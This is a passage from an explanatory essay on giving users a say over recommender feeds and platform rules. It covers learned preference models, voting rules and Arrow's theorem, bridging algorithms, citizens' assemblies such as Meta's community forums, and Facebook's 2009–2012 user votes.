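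Fifteen people stayed to the end and chose between the model the software had learned and the one they had written, without being told which was which. Ten preferred the learned model. On 50 new comparisons, the learned models matched participants' choices about 83 per cent of the time on average, and the handwritten ones about 78 per cent. One shelter director kept his handwritten rule even though the learned model predicted his answers better, because he thought policy should start from principles rather than individual cases.

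How the researchers asked also affected which values people expressed. One member of the charity's staff thought about driving time when she compared pairs, as she did in her daily work, but gave priority to poverty and income when she wrote rules. She eventually chose the model based on her comparisons, though someone in her position could reasonably have chosen the one based on her rules.

Choices and stated reasons can also conflict. In *Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System*, Siebert, Liscio and colleagues studied a survey in which 1,376 people divided 100 points among six energy policies for a Dutch municipality and could explain their choices. The values people mentioned did not always match those their points implied. When the researchers gave priority to the stated reasons, their estimates of people's values improved. A model could therefore predict someone's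 choices well but misjudge their values, which matters if it later votes on their behalf in cases they have never considered.

### Whose model counts for more?

For each donation, every participant's model ranked all the eligible recipients. Lee and colleagues combined the rankings with the Borda rule. If there are 100 eligible recipients, the one a model ranks first gets 99 points, the second gets 98, and so on down to 0. The software adds up each recipient's points from all the models. A staff member sees the top twelve, with an explanation of how each group ranked them, and makes the final decision.

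All but one participant thought a person's influence should depend on their role. The researchers averaged the participants' suggestions and divided each group's share evenly among its members.

| Group | Models | Share of the vote | Votes per model, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity staff | 3 | 46% | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24% | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19% | 3.2 |
| Donors | 6 | 11% | 1.8 |

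With equal votes, the three staff members would have had 13 per cent of the total. The participants gave them nearly half because the staff knew the whole operation. That is a reasonable argument, but it left the charity with much of the power it was supposed to be sharing.

Giving every group the same number of places isn't neutral either, since groups differ in size. Atzenhofer-Baumgartner, Vogeler and Kowald (2025), in *A Multistakeholder Approach to Value-Driven Co-Design of Recommender Systems Evaluation Metrics*, set up five focus groups of five experts each for a project on digital archives. One group covered platform owners, developers and moderators. Another covered the far larger population of researchers, teachers, students and the general public.

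Lee and colleagues tested the combined models on 1,760 past donations and compared the results with the staff's real decisions. The half of recipient organisations that received least got about 5 per cent of the donations under the staff and about 20 per cent under the algorithm. The median poverty rate in the recipients' neighbourhoods rose from 18.3 to 21.6 per cent, and the median trip shortened from 6.15 to 5.5 miles.

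The comparison doesn't show how much of this improvement came from participation. The staff tended to pick organisations they had used recently, and almost any software that considered the full list would have spread the food more evenly. Choosing recipients at random spread it more evenly still. A fairer test would compare the participants' algorithm with one written by experts alone. The participants did contribute a judgment about how to weigh need against distance, and the simulation suggests that following it would not have made trips longer.

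Some people had little or no control over the votes cast for them. Eight of the 23 participants left before the session for checking and choosing models, but their models' votes still counted. The people who ate the food had no models. The researchers relied on staff at the recipient organisations to speak for them, partly because these clients seldom knew how the donations worked and the charity had no contact details for them.

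Later research supports parts of the method and casts doubt on others. In *Participatory Algorithmic Management* (2021), Lee and another team adapted it to work schedules, with 25 shift workers and three managers. The workers' preferences about their own shifts varied widely, but their views on how to divide shifts fairly were more alike. In *On the Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler and colleagues asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, and repeated the questions in ten sessions over two weeks. In controversial cases, people changed their answers about 10 to 18 per cent of the time, so a model trained on answers from one session may partly reflect a passing mood.

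Using this method for a feed would be harder than using it for food donations. The census records neighbourhood poverty, but no public record measures how civil a post is, so the models would depend on the kind of measures that Ekstra Bladet's staff struggled to define. A small charity can also run 23 models for each donation, whereas a platform with a billion users would probably have to work with a sample of its users.

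### One set of ballots, three winners

The Borda rule is one of several aggregation rules, which are methods for turning many people's rankings or votes into one result. Suppose 100 people have to choose a default ranking rule from three candidates. Rule E ranks posts by engagement, rule W by whether people say a post was worth their time, and rule L favours local news.

| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
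|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | E (engagement) | W (worth my time) | L (local news) |
| 35 | L | W | E |
| 25 | W | L | E |

Under plurality voting, which counts only first choices, engagement wins with 40 votes, even though 60 of the 100 people rank it last. The Borda rule gives 2 points for a first place, 1 for a second and 0 for a third. Engagement gets 40 × 2 = 80 points, local news gets 35 × 2 + 25 × 1 = 95, and "worth my time" gets 25 × 2 + 75 × 1 = 125 and wins.

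"Worth my time" also wins if people vote on two options at a time, beating engagement by 60 to 40 and local news by 65 to 35. Another common method, the runoff, eliminates the option with the fewest first choices and transfers its votes to those voters' next choices. "Worth my time" has only 25 first choices, so it is eliminated, and local news then beats engagement by 60 to 40.

Each of the three candidates therefore wins under some familiar voting method, even though the voters' preferences stay the same. A company that wanted to keep the engagement rule could do so by choosing plurality voting and counting the votes honestly.

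### What Arrow proved

Arrow asked whether a cleverer method could avoid such problems. He required it to produce a consistent ranking of the options whatever rankings people submit. If everyone prefers one option to another, the method should rank that option higher. Whether engagement ranks above local news should depend only on how people compare those two, not on what they think of a third option. No single person's ranking should settle the result regardless of what everyone else wants. Arrow proved that no method can meet all of these conditions when there are three or more options, even though each condition sounds modest.

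The Borda rule fails the condition about third options. In the example, it puts local news ahead of engagement by 95 points to 80. Suppose the 35 supporters of local news move "worth my time" to first place, leaving local news second and engagement last. Local news then has only 35 + 25 = 60 points and falls behind engagement, which still has 80, even though nobody has changed how they rank those two against each other.

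Voting on two options at a time avoids that problem, but it can produce a cycle, so that whichever option the company adopts, a majority would prefer another. For example, if the 35 supporters of local news rank engagement second instead of last, engagement beats "worth my time" by 75 to 25, "worth my time" beats local news by 65 to 35, and local news beats engagement by 60 to 40.

Some votes give consistent answers despite Arrow's theorem. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting does so when people's preferences line up along a single scale. They did in the original example, where nobody ranked "worth my time" last because everyone saw it as either the best option or an acceptable compromise. Another way to avoid the theorem's limits is to ask people for scores out of ten instead of rankings. But adding up scores assumes that one person's eight means the same as another's,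 and it lets people gain influence by exaggerating.

Choosing an aggregation rule is therefore a value choice. Plurality favours the largest group, even if most other people strongly dislike what it wants. The Borda rule favours compromise, which seems more suitable for a default feed that everyone shares. In WeBuildAI, the researchers chose the Borda rule themselves because it is fairly simple and copes well with errors in estimates of what people want. Participants liked it, but several had trouble thinking of an alternative. One said he didn't "know what the alternative way to do it would be". His approval would be stronger evidence if he had seen the same votes counted in several ways.

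A committee in the Swiss city of Winterthur had more influence over the method. *Komitee Equal Shares* (Yang and Scheurer, 2025) describes how 38 residents, invited by lot, divided 378,901 Swiss francs among 43 cultural projects. They agreed on eight aims, such as curiosity and support for newcomers, and set a weight for each. They also decided how much of the money to allocate by individual votes and how much by the judgments of small groups that assessed projects against the aims. Their suggestions for the groups' share ranged from 20 to 80 per cent and averaged almost exactly 50, so the committee used an even split. Afterwards, participants could see "voting receipts" that showed which people and aims each project's funding came from.

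The underlying method, called equal shares, gives every voter an equal part of the budget to spend on projects they support. It could suit feeds, because a feed has many places and they needn't all go to one winner. Suppose 60 of 100 people want national politics and 40 want local news in a shared list of ten posts. If the posts with the most votes win, politics can take all ten places. If each person instead controls a tenth of a place, the 60 can fill six places with political posts and the 40 can fill four with local news.

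Other people invented this method, decided to offer it to the residents of Winterthur, and chose to average their answers about the split. The residents could still change numbers that affected who got the money. Users of a feed could similarly set the share of places that a majority can't take.

### Rewarding approval from opposing groups

Bridging gives priority to items that win approval from groups that usually disagree. Suppose two opposing groups of 100 people each rate two posts.

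| | Approval in group 1 | Approval in group 2 | Total approval | Approval in the less favourable group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post C | 95 | 15 | 110 | 15 |
| Post D | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50 |

Post C wins on total approval, but post D wins if each post is scored by its approval from whichever group likes it less. Under that rule, strong approval from one group isn't enough for a post to win.

Community Notes, the system that X uses to add corrections and context to posts, works on a similar principle. Volunteers write the notes and other volunteers rate them. The software infers from past ratings who tends to disagree with whom, without asking raters about their politics. In *Birdwatch* (2022), Wojcik and colleagues describe a model that explains each rating by how generous the rater generally is, how well the rater's outlook matches the note's slant, and how helpful the note is after allowing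 for both. X shows a note if its helpfulness score is high enough, and a note that people like only for its slant scores low.

Many people can take part in such a system without having any say over how it works. Raters judge whether a note is helpful, while X's designers decided that agreement across a divide should count, how to detect the divide and how much agreement is enough. Collecting more ratings would not show whether the raters approve of those decisions.

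The choice of formula can change which post ranks higher. Suppose 90 per cent of the first group and 40 per cent of the second approve of one post, while 50 and 45 per cent approve of another. If designers score each post by its lower figure, the second post wins by 45 to 40. If they multiply the two figures, the first wins by 0.36 to 0.225. Both formulas reward approval from both groups, but multiplication lets strong support in one make up for weaker support in the other.

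Bridging also gives each group something close to a veto, which may be unfair if one side has good reason to complain. If 90 per cent of tenants and 20 per cent of landlords approved of the furious post from tenants without heating, a bridging rule would rank it below a bland post that half of each group liked. Bridging could also disadvantage minorities. If seven of eight dialect speakers approve of a post in their dialect but only 20 of the other 92 users do, the lower of its two scores is about 22 per cent. Bridging would help the dialect speakers to hold back posts that insult them, but not to find readers for their own. These examples don't show whether bridging makes opposing groups less hostile to each other.

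### Is it participation or public relations?

Critics use the term "participation-washing" for projects that involve people mainly to make an organisation's decisions look legitimate. In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2022), Sloane and colleagues also point out that much participation is work, often unpaid, such as labelling data that a company profits from. Ekstrand and colleagues cite a related complaint that many co-design projects amount to a single workshop or focus group in which users comment on something designers have already made.

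Participants' satisfaction can't settle whether the charge is fair, because real power-sharing and good public relations might well both produce it. Eight people in WeBuildAI came to see the charity more favourably, and four felt more motivated to work with it. But one volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing that its staff gave little weight to food access, income and poverty, although she still thought the algorithm was fair. She could discover this only because the researchers had shown participants how each group's models differed, which an organisation that only wanted approval would have had little reason to allow.

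Supporters of co-design can reply that the criticism is a reason to strengthen participation. Ekstrand and colleagues call for "meaningful control", including equal authority over whether a system is ready to launch. That answers the objection in principle, but they acknowledge that sharing power can conflict with a company's need for revenue, and a commercial platform may never agree to share it.

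A more modest reply is that consultation can be worthwhile if the company is honest about it. A company deceives people when it presents their advice as consent. To avoid that, it could say in advance which decisions participants will make and which it will keep, pay them for their time, and publish its reasons whenever it rejects their proposals.

It also matters whether participants' decisions bind the organisation even when they go against its interests. In Winterthur, the residents' votes determined where a foundation's money went. The workshops at Ekstra Bladet and in HERMES produced draft measures and a checklist, but the companies could decide what to do with them.

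## What happens when platform users deliberate about platform rules?

The staff at Ekstra Bladet and the volunteers at 412 Food Rescue helped design a ranking rule because they already had a role in the organisation. Most users of a large platform have no such role, so a company that wants their considered view has to find a few people to represent the rest. In early 2022 Meta tried this with about 250 Facebook users. They generally opposed one of the options it presented, which was to show certain posts to fewer people.

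### How a mini-public works

A mini-public is a group of people selected by lot or sampling to resemble a population and asked to deliberate. Citizens' assemblies, citizens' juries and deliberative polls are all mini-publics.

Suppose a platform wants a panel of 100 users. It invites 20,000 users at random and 1,000 accept. Software then draws 100 of those who accepted, in proportions that match all users by age, sex, region and language. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) describes the same kind of lottery among people who have opted in, and proposes that mini-publics give or refuse consent to uses of people's data on everyone's behalf. Quotas can correct only for characteristics that the organisers measure, and people who accept an invitation probably have more free time and more interest in platform policy than people who ignore it.

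The members first read a briefing that sets out the arguments on each side. They discuss it in small groups, where a facilitator keeps order and encourages quiet people to speak but offers no opinions. Each group agrees on questions for a panel of experts, who answer them in front of everyone. A citizens' assembly usually ends with a vote on recommendations.

In a deliberative poll, a method devised by the political scientist James Fishkin, members fill in the same questionnaire before and after their discussions, and the organisers compare the answers. The members don't have to agree. According to *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026), the aim is to learn what people would think about a subject if they could consider it under good conditions. This is close to the idea of a reflected moral judgment, though whether people judge better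 afterwards is a separate question.

Even a well-chosen panel can leave a minority out of many conversations. If 8 of the 100 members speak the minority dialect and the organisers divide everyone at random into ten groups of ten, about four groups will have no dialect speaker. Those groups may discuss whether to demote dialect posts without hearing from anyone who writes them. Reshuffling the groups between sessions would help.

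Many mini-publics now meet by video. Gelauff and two colleagues built a platform at Stanford University that more than 30,000 people used between 2018 and 2025. Software, rather than a human facilitator, manages a queue of speakers, gives each up to 45 seconds and privately prompts people who have said little. The platform saves the cost of travel, venues and trained staff, but its developers say they have not managed to reproduce the mutual understanding that people gain over coffee and shared meals.

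### A company that commits itself in advance

The technologist Aviv Ovadya adapted the citizens' assembly to company decisions in *Towards Platform Democracy*, a 2021 Belfer Center working paper. Ovadya calls this a platform assembly and lists "What should recommendation engines reward?" among the questions it might answer. The paper's detailed example is about political advertising on Facebook in the United States.

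Under Ovadya's proposal, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, would give an impartial organisation a fixed sum of money and a defined question, and say in advance what Facebook would do with the answer. The organisation would invite politicians, campaigners, academics and Facebook's own staff to argue for the policies they prefer. All American users, and possibly non-users, could enter a lottery for about 100 paid places. The people chosen would spend one to three weekends learning about the subject and at least one more debating proposals, then vote on each proposal. Facebook would then have to act on the answer as it had promised. Ovadya thinks the process could take less than three months.

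The advance commitment separates this from a large focus group. In Ovadya's illustration, Facebook might agree to carry out any recommendation that wins more than 70 per cent of the vote, and to explain in detail why it rejects any other that wins more than 50 per cent. A weaker version would promise only the explanations.

How much such a promise is worth depends on how the assembly words its recommendations. If ninety members voted for a feed that "rewards useful posts", the company could say its feed already does. A recommendation to cut the comment weight from 10 to 2 would be much harder to evade, but the members would need to understand what else the change might do. As at the Dutch broadcaster NPO, somebody would have to turn the value into an instruction that engineers could follow. An assembly could ask engineers to draft two or three such instructions, then vote on them.

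The 70 per cent threshold also gives minorities only modest protection. If 71 of 100 members voted to demote dialect posts, Facebook would have promised to do it.

### Should Facebook show misleading climate posts to fewer people?

Meta ran its pilot between February and April 2022, soon after Ovadya's paper appeared. It hired a consultancy, the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), which held three online assemblies with users from Brazil, France, India, Nigeria and the United States. Meta's *Our Community Forum on Climate Misinformation* reports 257 participants.

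The question was what Meta should do about climate posts that might mislead people but made no claim that fact-checkers could prove false. Such a post might express distrust of climate scientists, for example, or doubt that a proposed solution will work. Over three days, the participants heard from specialists on climate misinformation, freedom of expression and Meta's existing policies, and talked in small groups and all together. BIT reports that they then voted on four options:

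- inform users, for example with a warning or a label stating an authoritative fact;
- reduce the spread of the posts, for example by ranking them lower or making them harder to share;
- prohibit the posts;
- take no action.

Informing users was the most popular option in all three assemblies and all five countries. Participants generally opposed ranking the posts lower because they thought it would reduce discussion of climate change. American participants disagreed sharply about which option was worst. Some strongly opposed doing nothing and others opposed a ban, but people across the political spectrum could accept labels and links to further information. Some participants also suggested that Meta act more firmly when someone claimed expertise, such as a doctorate, without evidence.

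The public learned about this result in stages. When Platformer's *Facebook's big new experiment in governance* broke the story that September, Meta said that the groups had reached a similar consensus but would not say what they had decided. On the same day, BIT announced that the assemblies wanted Meta to take some action "to curb the spread" of such content. BIT's fuller account a month later reported participants' opposition to downranking. Anyone who had read only its first announcement could easily have thought that participants wanted the posts to reach fewer people.

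They had a serious reason for opposing downranking. They weighed open discussion against accuracy, and their conclusion fits Brown's view that demoting a post needs justification. But they lacked important information, because BIT admits it did not tell them how well each option was likely to work. BIT says future assemblies should hear the available evidence, including evidence that an option can backfire.

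The missing evidence could have changed the vote. Suppose a post would mislead 2,000 people. Halving its reach would leave 1,000 misled. A label that made one in ten think again would leave 1,800 misled, but a label that worked on eight in ten would leave only 400, without reducing how many people could see and discuss the post. Someone who cared about both accuracy and discussion would want to know which case was closer to the truth. BIT also found that some participants had trouble telling misleading posts from provably false ones, so they may not all have been voting on the same thing.

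The four options also left the general ranking formula unchanged. If a misleading post ranks high because it provokes angry comments, giving comments less weight for every post would reduce its reach without singling out anyone's opinion on climate change. People who disliked downranking because it stifled debate might have accepted this change, but it was not among the examples they received.

When BIT asked Meta what it would do with the results, Meta replied that it had built the lessons into several "ongoing efforts" to inform people. It was working with climate communication researchers, launching a tool for attaching trusted information to comments, expanding its Climate Science Center and publishing a page about its approach to climate content. All of this fits the participants' first choice. But Meta was already making some of these efforts, so the list doesn't show what the assemblies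 changed. Meta's page on the pilot, updated in March 2026, describes it as a "proof of concept" and mentions no resulting change of policy.

### A forum on harassment in virtual worlds

Meta next ran a much larger exercise. In December 2022 it asked people in 32 countries how platforms should deal with bullying and harassment in virtual reality, particularly in "members-only worlds", private spaces that users create and others join by invitation. Harris (2022) announced the exercise for Meta in *Improving People's Experiences Through Community Forums*. The recommendations would be non-binding, but the company promised to publish the results, respond to them and explain any action it took.

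Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab directed the forum as a deliberative poll. Participants spent a weekend discussing 56 proposals, each with arguments for and against. They alternated between small groups on Stanford's video platform and sessions with experts who held competing views. A control group of similar size answered the same questionnaires without deliberating.

Published counts of the participants differ. Harris expected nearly 6,000. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Results of First Global Deliberative Poll* gives more than 6,300, and *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the data, gives 6,342. Meta's page about the forum gives 6,488 in one place and 6,000, apparently rounded, in another. The gap of 146 between 6,488 and 6,342 might be people who joined but did not finish the final questionnaire, though Meta's page doesn't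 explain it. A difference of about 2 per cent hardly affects the findings.

The table shows what percentage of participants supported some of the proposals for members-only worlds, before and after deliberating. Most of these proposals concern worlds with repeated bullying or harassment. The last column applies Ovadya's illustrative thresholds, which Meta had not adopted.

| Proposal | Before | After | Under Ovadya's thresholds |
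|---|---|---|---|
| Warn people when they enter | 76 | 85 | Carry out |
| Make creators take a course in moderation | 67 | 78 | Carry out |
| Give platforms access to video from members-only worlds | 59 | 71 | Carry out |
| Take action against creators | 57 | 67 | Carry out or explain |
| Make the world less visible to users | 53 | 63 | Carry out or explain |
| Stop creators making money from the world | 49 | 54 | Carry out or explain |
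| Stop creators inviting more people | 43 | 49 | No duty |
| Stop creators making more such worlds | 38 | 45 | No duty |
| Remove the world | 39 | 43 | No duty |

Support rose for all of these measures, but the harshest still lacked majority support. Some of the percentages make the changes in opinion look larger than they were. Support for access to video rose by 12 percentage points, but the average rating rose only from 6.8 to 7.3 out of 10. Many people may have shifted only slightly, from neutral to mildly in favour.

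People sometimes change their answers just because they are asked twice, so participants' changes need to be compared with those of a control group. Stanford's announcement gives the participants' changes without the control group's for comparison. Goyal and colleagues did compare the two groups, and they say the organisers assigned people to them at random. However, they measured whether people changed places relative to one another rather than average support.

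Suppose three people rate a proposal 2, 5 and 8. If each rating goes up by one point, the average rises but the order stays the same, as might happen if everyone followed the group. If only the first person's rating changes, from 2 to 6, that sceptic now rates the proposal higher than the person who gave it 5. The study used Kendall's rank correlation, which is the number of pairs that kept their order minus the number that swapped, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 3 ÷ 3 = 1 in the first case and (2 − 1) ÷ 3, or about 0.33, in the second.

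On 97 per cent of the 71 opinion questions, the correlation was lower among people who had deliberated than in the control group. Deliberation therefore seems to have reshuffled opinions more than a repeated survey did. Participants' opinions converged on some questions and spread out on others, while opinions in the control group consistently converged. Goyal and colleagues take the reshuffling as a sign that people reconsidered their views, though it doesn't show that the new views were better.

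In the climate pilot, Facebook users generally opposed giving misleading posts less reach, but 63 per cent of the forum's participants wanted to make worlds with repeated harassment less visible. The comparison is loose because the groups and settings differed. Still, it would be consistent for people to accept downranking as a response to mistreatment but reject it as a response to doubtful opinions. A company that only asked users whether they approve of downranking in general would miss that distinction.

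### What Meta did with the results

Stanford published the results in June 2023. On the same day, Clegg (2023) wrote for Meta in *Bringing People Together to Inform Decision-Making on Generative AI* that the forum had provided "valuable insights" and shown that the method could work globally. In the post, he announced another forum but no action in response to this one, although Harris had promised an explanation of any action.

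Meta has since credited the forum with one product change, saying it "played a direct role" in the decision to offer "mute assist", a form of automatic speech detection, to people who create public worlds on its Horizon platform. This change affects what people hear in a virtual room rather than what a recommender system shows them. It also applies to public worlds, whereas the forum's central question was about private ones.

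Another of Meta's rules looks closer to what the participants wanted. According to Meta's *What happens when you report someone in a members-only world in Worlds*, a visible members-only world becomes hidden if a report of misconduct remains unresolved after 14 days. If the creator still does nothing, Meta may block new members and eventually remove the world permanently. Hiding the world resembles a measure that 63 per cent of participants supported, but the later penalties resemble two that most did not support. The rule is also triggered by unresolved reports rather than repeated bullying. The resemblance is therefore weak evidence that the forum influenced the rule.

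None of the exercises described here appears to have changed a live ranking rule. Participants in the climate pilot may have wanted that outcome, since they advised against downranking. Most of the other exercises did not cover feeds. Since 2023, Meta has held two forums on generative AI, one on AI agents and one on wearable devices, according to its list updated in June 2026. Meta says it chooses subjects that are significant, involve difficult trade-offs and affect more than one product. The weight its feeds give to comments seems to meet all three criteria.

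### What do citizens ask for when they write the proposals?

In both Meta exercises, participants mainly judged proposals that other people had written. In the Citizens' Parliaments on Media and Democracy, which an EU-funded research project held between March and June 2025, the citizens wrote the resolutions themselves. Twenty people in each of four countries (Austria, the Czech Republic, Ireland and Slovenia) met for four full days. According to *Future roadmap for European media and democracy* (Sedlaczek, Peissl and colleagues, 2026), the researchers set three broad topics: media systems and regulation, representation in the media, and participation in and through the media. The citizens chose the subtopics and questioned experts.

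They adopted 133 resolutions, of which 50 came from Austria, 31 from the Czech Republic, 30 from Slovenia and 22 from Ireland. Most concerned journalism, public funding, media literacy and the representation of minorities. Only three mentioned algorithms:

- Austria's resolution 48 said that digital platforms should have to disclose their algorithms and label content created by bots. It also called for proof of identity and a minimum age of 14 for opening an account.
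- Austria's resolution 50 called on social media companies and the EU to adapt algorithms so that fewer "bubbles" form and harden, in order to strengthen the diversity of opinion.
- Ireland's fourth resolution on participation asked the EU to examine personalised algorithms regularly, with the aim of reducing personalisation and targeting.

The small number suggests that people who deliberate about the media in general will not necessarily produce detailed instructions for a feed. It doesn't show that citizens care little about ranking. The topics covered the media as a whole, and someone who had spent a day on the funding of local newspapers might well have more to say about that.

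Disclosure is the easiest of the three requests to carry out, and X's release of its code and weights in August 2026 partly meets it. Reducing bubbles is much harder to turn into a requirement. An engineer might reduce the penalty that X's 2025 code put on posts from strangers. But the model would still rank strangers' posts higher if the viewer was likely to enjoy them, and many of those posts would come from people who share the viewer's opinions. The engineer could claim to have followed the resolution while the bubble stayed much the same. Before voting, the citizens could have asked for examples of feeds that would and wouldn't comply.

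Another Irish resolution would require platforms to let users delay their own posts. It doesn't mention algorithms, but it would give people time to think before they publish, which is one of the conditions for reflected judgment. The resolutions have no legal force, so their effect depends on whether the EU or the companies adopt them.

### Who sets the question, and who can ignore the answer?

Technology companies have now commissioned enough of these exercises for critics to ask what the companies gain from them. In *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects*, Malkin and Alnemr (2024) examine how Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic came to sponsor deliberation, how they designed it and what came of it. Malkin also told Democracy Technologies, a publication that observed Meta's 2023 forum on AI chatbots, that governments rarely approach such projects as neutral parties. By the time governments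 select experts and participants, she said, "a ceiling has been set" on what people can discuss. The publication adds that the involvement of private companies complicates the problem further.

Meta similarly limited what its forums could decide. Its AI and governance teams chose the 2023 forum's topics with Stanford. The climate pilot offered four options, none of which let participants challenge how the feed normally works. A sponsor can let participants choose freely among the options and still exclude the one that would most harm its interests.

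Democracy Technologies reported that Meta had made no prior agreement about what it would do after its 2023 forum, and that some participants seemed confused about why the company was consulting them. Governments often promise only to "consider" a panel's recommendations, but voters can punish them for ignoring the advice, and Meta's users have no comparable power. Asked about this, Kris Rose of Meta's governance team called it "a fair question" and said that people would understandably want a real commitment to using the results.

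Participants were more confident. At the end of the 2022 harassment forum, 79 per cent said they trusted Meta to take the results seriously. Meta had not yet responded, so the figure reflects how the process made them feel, not what the company did. In the climate pilot, BIT found that support for using similar assemblies again depended on Meta acting on users' recommendations.

The advice from these exercises is probably still worth having, and a company probably learns more from 6,000 informed people than from a quick survey. That makes Ovadya's advance commitment more important, because without one an outsider can't tell whether a company followed the advice or would have done the same thing anyway. A commitment wouldn't determine who chooses the question. Ovadya suggests that an independent body such as Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about individual posts,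 could choose subjects for assemblies.

### Do the experts decide the outcome?

Participants depend on experts for much of what they learn, so whoever picks the experts may influence the conclusions. Kennedy, Steedman and Jones (2022), in *Researching Public Trust in Datafication*, considered this problem in their own citizens' jury. In 2019 they asked 12 people to spend a day working out what would make data-driven systems trustworthy. They couldn't afford outside witnesses, so Kennedy and Jones served as the experts and Steedman as the facilitator.

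Kennedy and Jones tried to present a balance of views, as a teacher might, but they and Steedman conclude that the two experts' backgrounds, employers and ways of speaking helped shape what the jurors decided, and that any other experts would have shaped it too. They also cite the UK's data protection regulator, which had used juries to study explanations of AI decisions. The regulator warned that those jurors may have undervalued explanations because the organisers had stressed how accurate AI systems were and not mentioned their limits.

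This influence is easier to see when jurors write a draft before hearing an expert. In the morning, the jurors drafted their criteria for trusting a system, heard Kennedy, and then revised the criteria, so anyone could compare the two drafts. In the afternoon they heard Jones before drafting, which left no record of what they would have written without the presentation. Even the morning comparison can't show whether a good argument or undue influence changed the jurors' criteria, and 12 people are too few to support general conclusions. A better test would give several similar juries the same question but different experts.

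Gelauff and colleagues describe a trial in Finland that randomly assigned people to deliberate in person with a human moderator, by ordinary video call with a human moderator, or on Stanford's platform without one. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups. This suggests that human moderators did not cause most of the change, at least on that subject. But the software has some influence too. Stanford's platform can prompt a quiet participant with the argument the group has discussed least, chosen from a list that somebody had to write.

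The harassment forum used competing experts, and more than 80 per cent of participants thought the experts had presented different views in a balanced way. But participants can judge balance only among the views they hear. If nobody on the panel proposes giving comments less weight, few people will notice that the option is missing. Ovadya's design partly addresses this problem by letting members call for further experts as they learn more.

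### Panels that agreed with existing policy

The most severe criticism comes from *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (Petit and Oleart, 2026). Petit and Oleart observed the European Commission's 2023 panel on virtual worlds and a 2024 panel on AI that Belgium organised during its presidency of the Council of the EU. Each panel met for three weekends. "Citizenwashing" means making a policy appear to come from citizens when the organisers never seriously intended to let citizens change it.

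Petit and Oleart compare how the organisers framed the subject, how they ran the sessions and what the citizens recommended. Both panels introduced participants to the technology with demonstrations like those at a trade show. The recommendations largely matched the EU's existing policy of investing in new technology and working with private companies. Petit and Oleart accept that citizens may agree with a policy for good reasons. But large technology companies had lobbied heavily on EU digital policy, and Petit and Oleart object that the panels made it look as though the public had independently reached positions those companies had helped to shape.

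Agreement alone can't prove this, because the policy may have been popular anyway, or a panel with different organisers might have reached the same view. Petit and Oleart observed how the framing worked in the room but had no second panel with a different framing for comparison. Their account of the demonstrations is still a good reason for suspicion, because people who first encounter a technology at a trade show will probably find it easier to discuss how to develop it than whether they want it.

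The climate pilot raises the same suspicion, since its participants preferred the kind of measure that Meta was already taking. A recommendation that went against the sponsor's business interests would be a harder test of its sincerity, such as giving comments less weight when this reduced the time people spent in the app.

Petit and Oleart also draw on the philosopher Cristina Lafont, who argues that mini-publics ask everyone else to defer blindly to a few people they did not choose. She writes, "Empowering the few is hardly ever a way of empowering the many." The user in Vienna might reasonably ask why 100 strangers who spent three weekends on the comment weight should decide it for her. Ovadya would broadcast the expert hearings so she could follow the same arguments, though most users would probably not watch.

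Petit and Oleart would rather connect panels to organisations that represent large numbers of people, such as trade unions, political parties and campaign groups. Organisers often limit the involvement of such groups, partly because the groups have their own interests. But these groups also have members, staff and experience of arguing with powerful institutions. A creators' union with the right to submit proposals to an assembly could put the comment weight on the agenda even if the company preferred to discuss labels.

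## Can users hold lasting power over a feed?

As soon as an assembly ends, the company can change the comment weight again. Jonathan Stray, lead author of the 2022 synthesis, told a panel that large platforms test thousands of changes to their recommender systems every year, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Building democracy into recommender systems will require new tools and frameworks*. Users who want a lasting say need an arrangement that will still exist when the company makes its next change.

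The table compares six arrangements. Citizen boards, platform councils and the daily ballot are proposals.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | What they may decide | Does the result bind the operator? | How a decision reaches the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's user votes, 2009–2012 | Any active user | Changes to the terms and data policy | Only if more than 30 per cent of users voted | No route, because the votes excluded products |
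| Citizen boards | 51 citizens per platform, chosen by lot | Which ranking algorithms the platform may use | Yes, by law | The board commissions engineers |
| Platform councils | Users and experts | Rules and hard cases, mostly about removing posts | Proposals differ | The company carries out the rulings |
| Blacksky's People's Assembly | Community members | Opinions on any statement that members post | No stated duty | Blacksky's own team makes the change |
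| Daily ballot | Anyone who opens the app | One day's priorities | Yes, within limits the platform sets | Software adjusts the ranking |
| EU Digital Services Act | Affected groups, if the platform consults them | Nothing, but they can advise | The platform must reduce risks but need not take the advice | The platform redesigns its system |

### Facebook's user votes

In February 2009 Facebook changed its terms so that it could go on using people's information for advertising after they had left the site. Users and privacy groups protested, and before the month was out the company had backed down and promised a vote. Facebook (2009) announced that users could comment on new drafts for a month and then vote on them. The result would be binding if more than 30 per cent of active users took part. Later policy changes would go to a vote only if enough people commented, and the company set that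 number at 7,000, according to Engelmann, Grossklags and Papakyriakopoulos, in *A Democracy called Facebook?*

The company kept a large exception for "independent decisions about the timing and rollout of products", which it would continue to make without a comment period or a vote. A new comment weight would almost certainly have counted as a product decision, so users could vote on legal documents but not on the ranking rule.

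Three of twelve policy proposals reached a vote.

| Vote | Active users | Votes needed | Votes cast | Result | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | 200 million | 60 million | More than 600,000 | 74% for the new rules | Adopted them |
| June 2012 | More than 900 million | 270 million | 342,632 | 87% against | Adopted them |
| December 2012 | 1.06 billion | 318 million | 668,872 | 88% against | Adopted them |

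In 2009 the voters and the company wanted the same thing, so the low turnout made no difference. Facebook's general counsel said the company would consider lowering the turnout threshold, as Ortutay (2009) reported in *Facebook to adopt new rules despite vote shortfall*. The threshold was still 30 per cent in June 2012, by which time a website run by privacy campaigner Max Schrems had helped gather enough comments to force a second vote. Facebook treated the result of that vote as advisory, according to the company statement in the Benton Institute's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote*.

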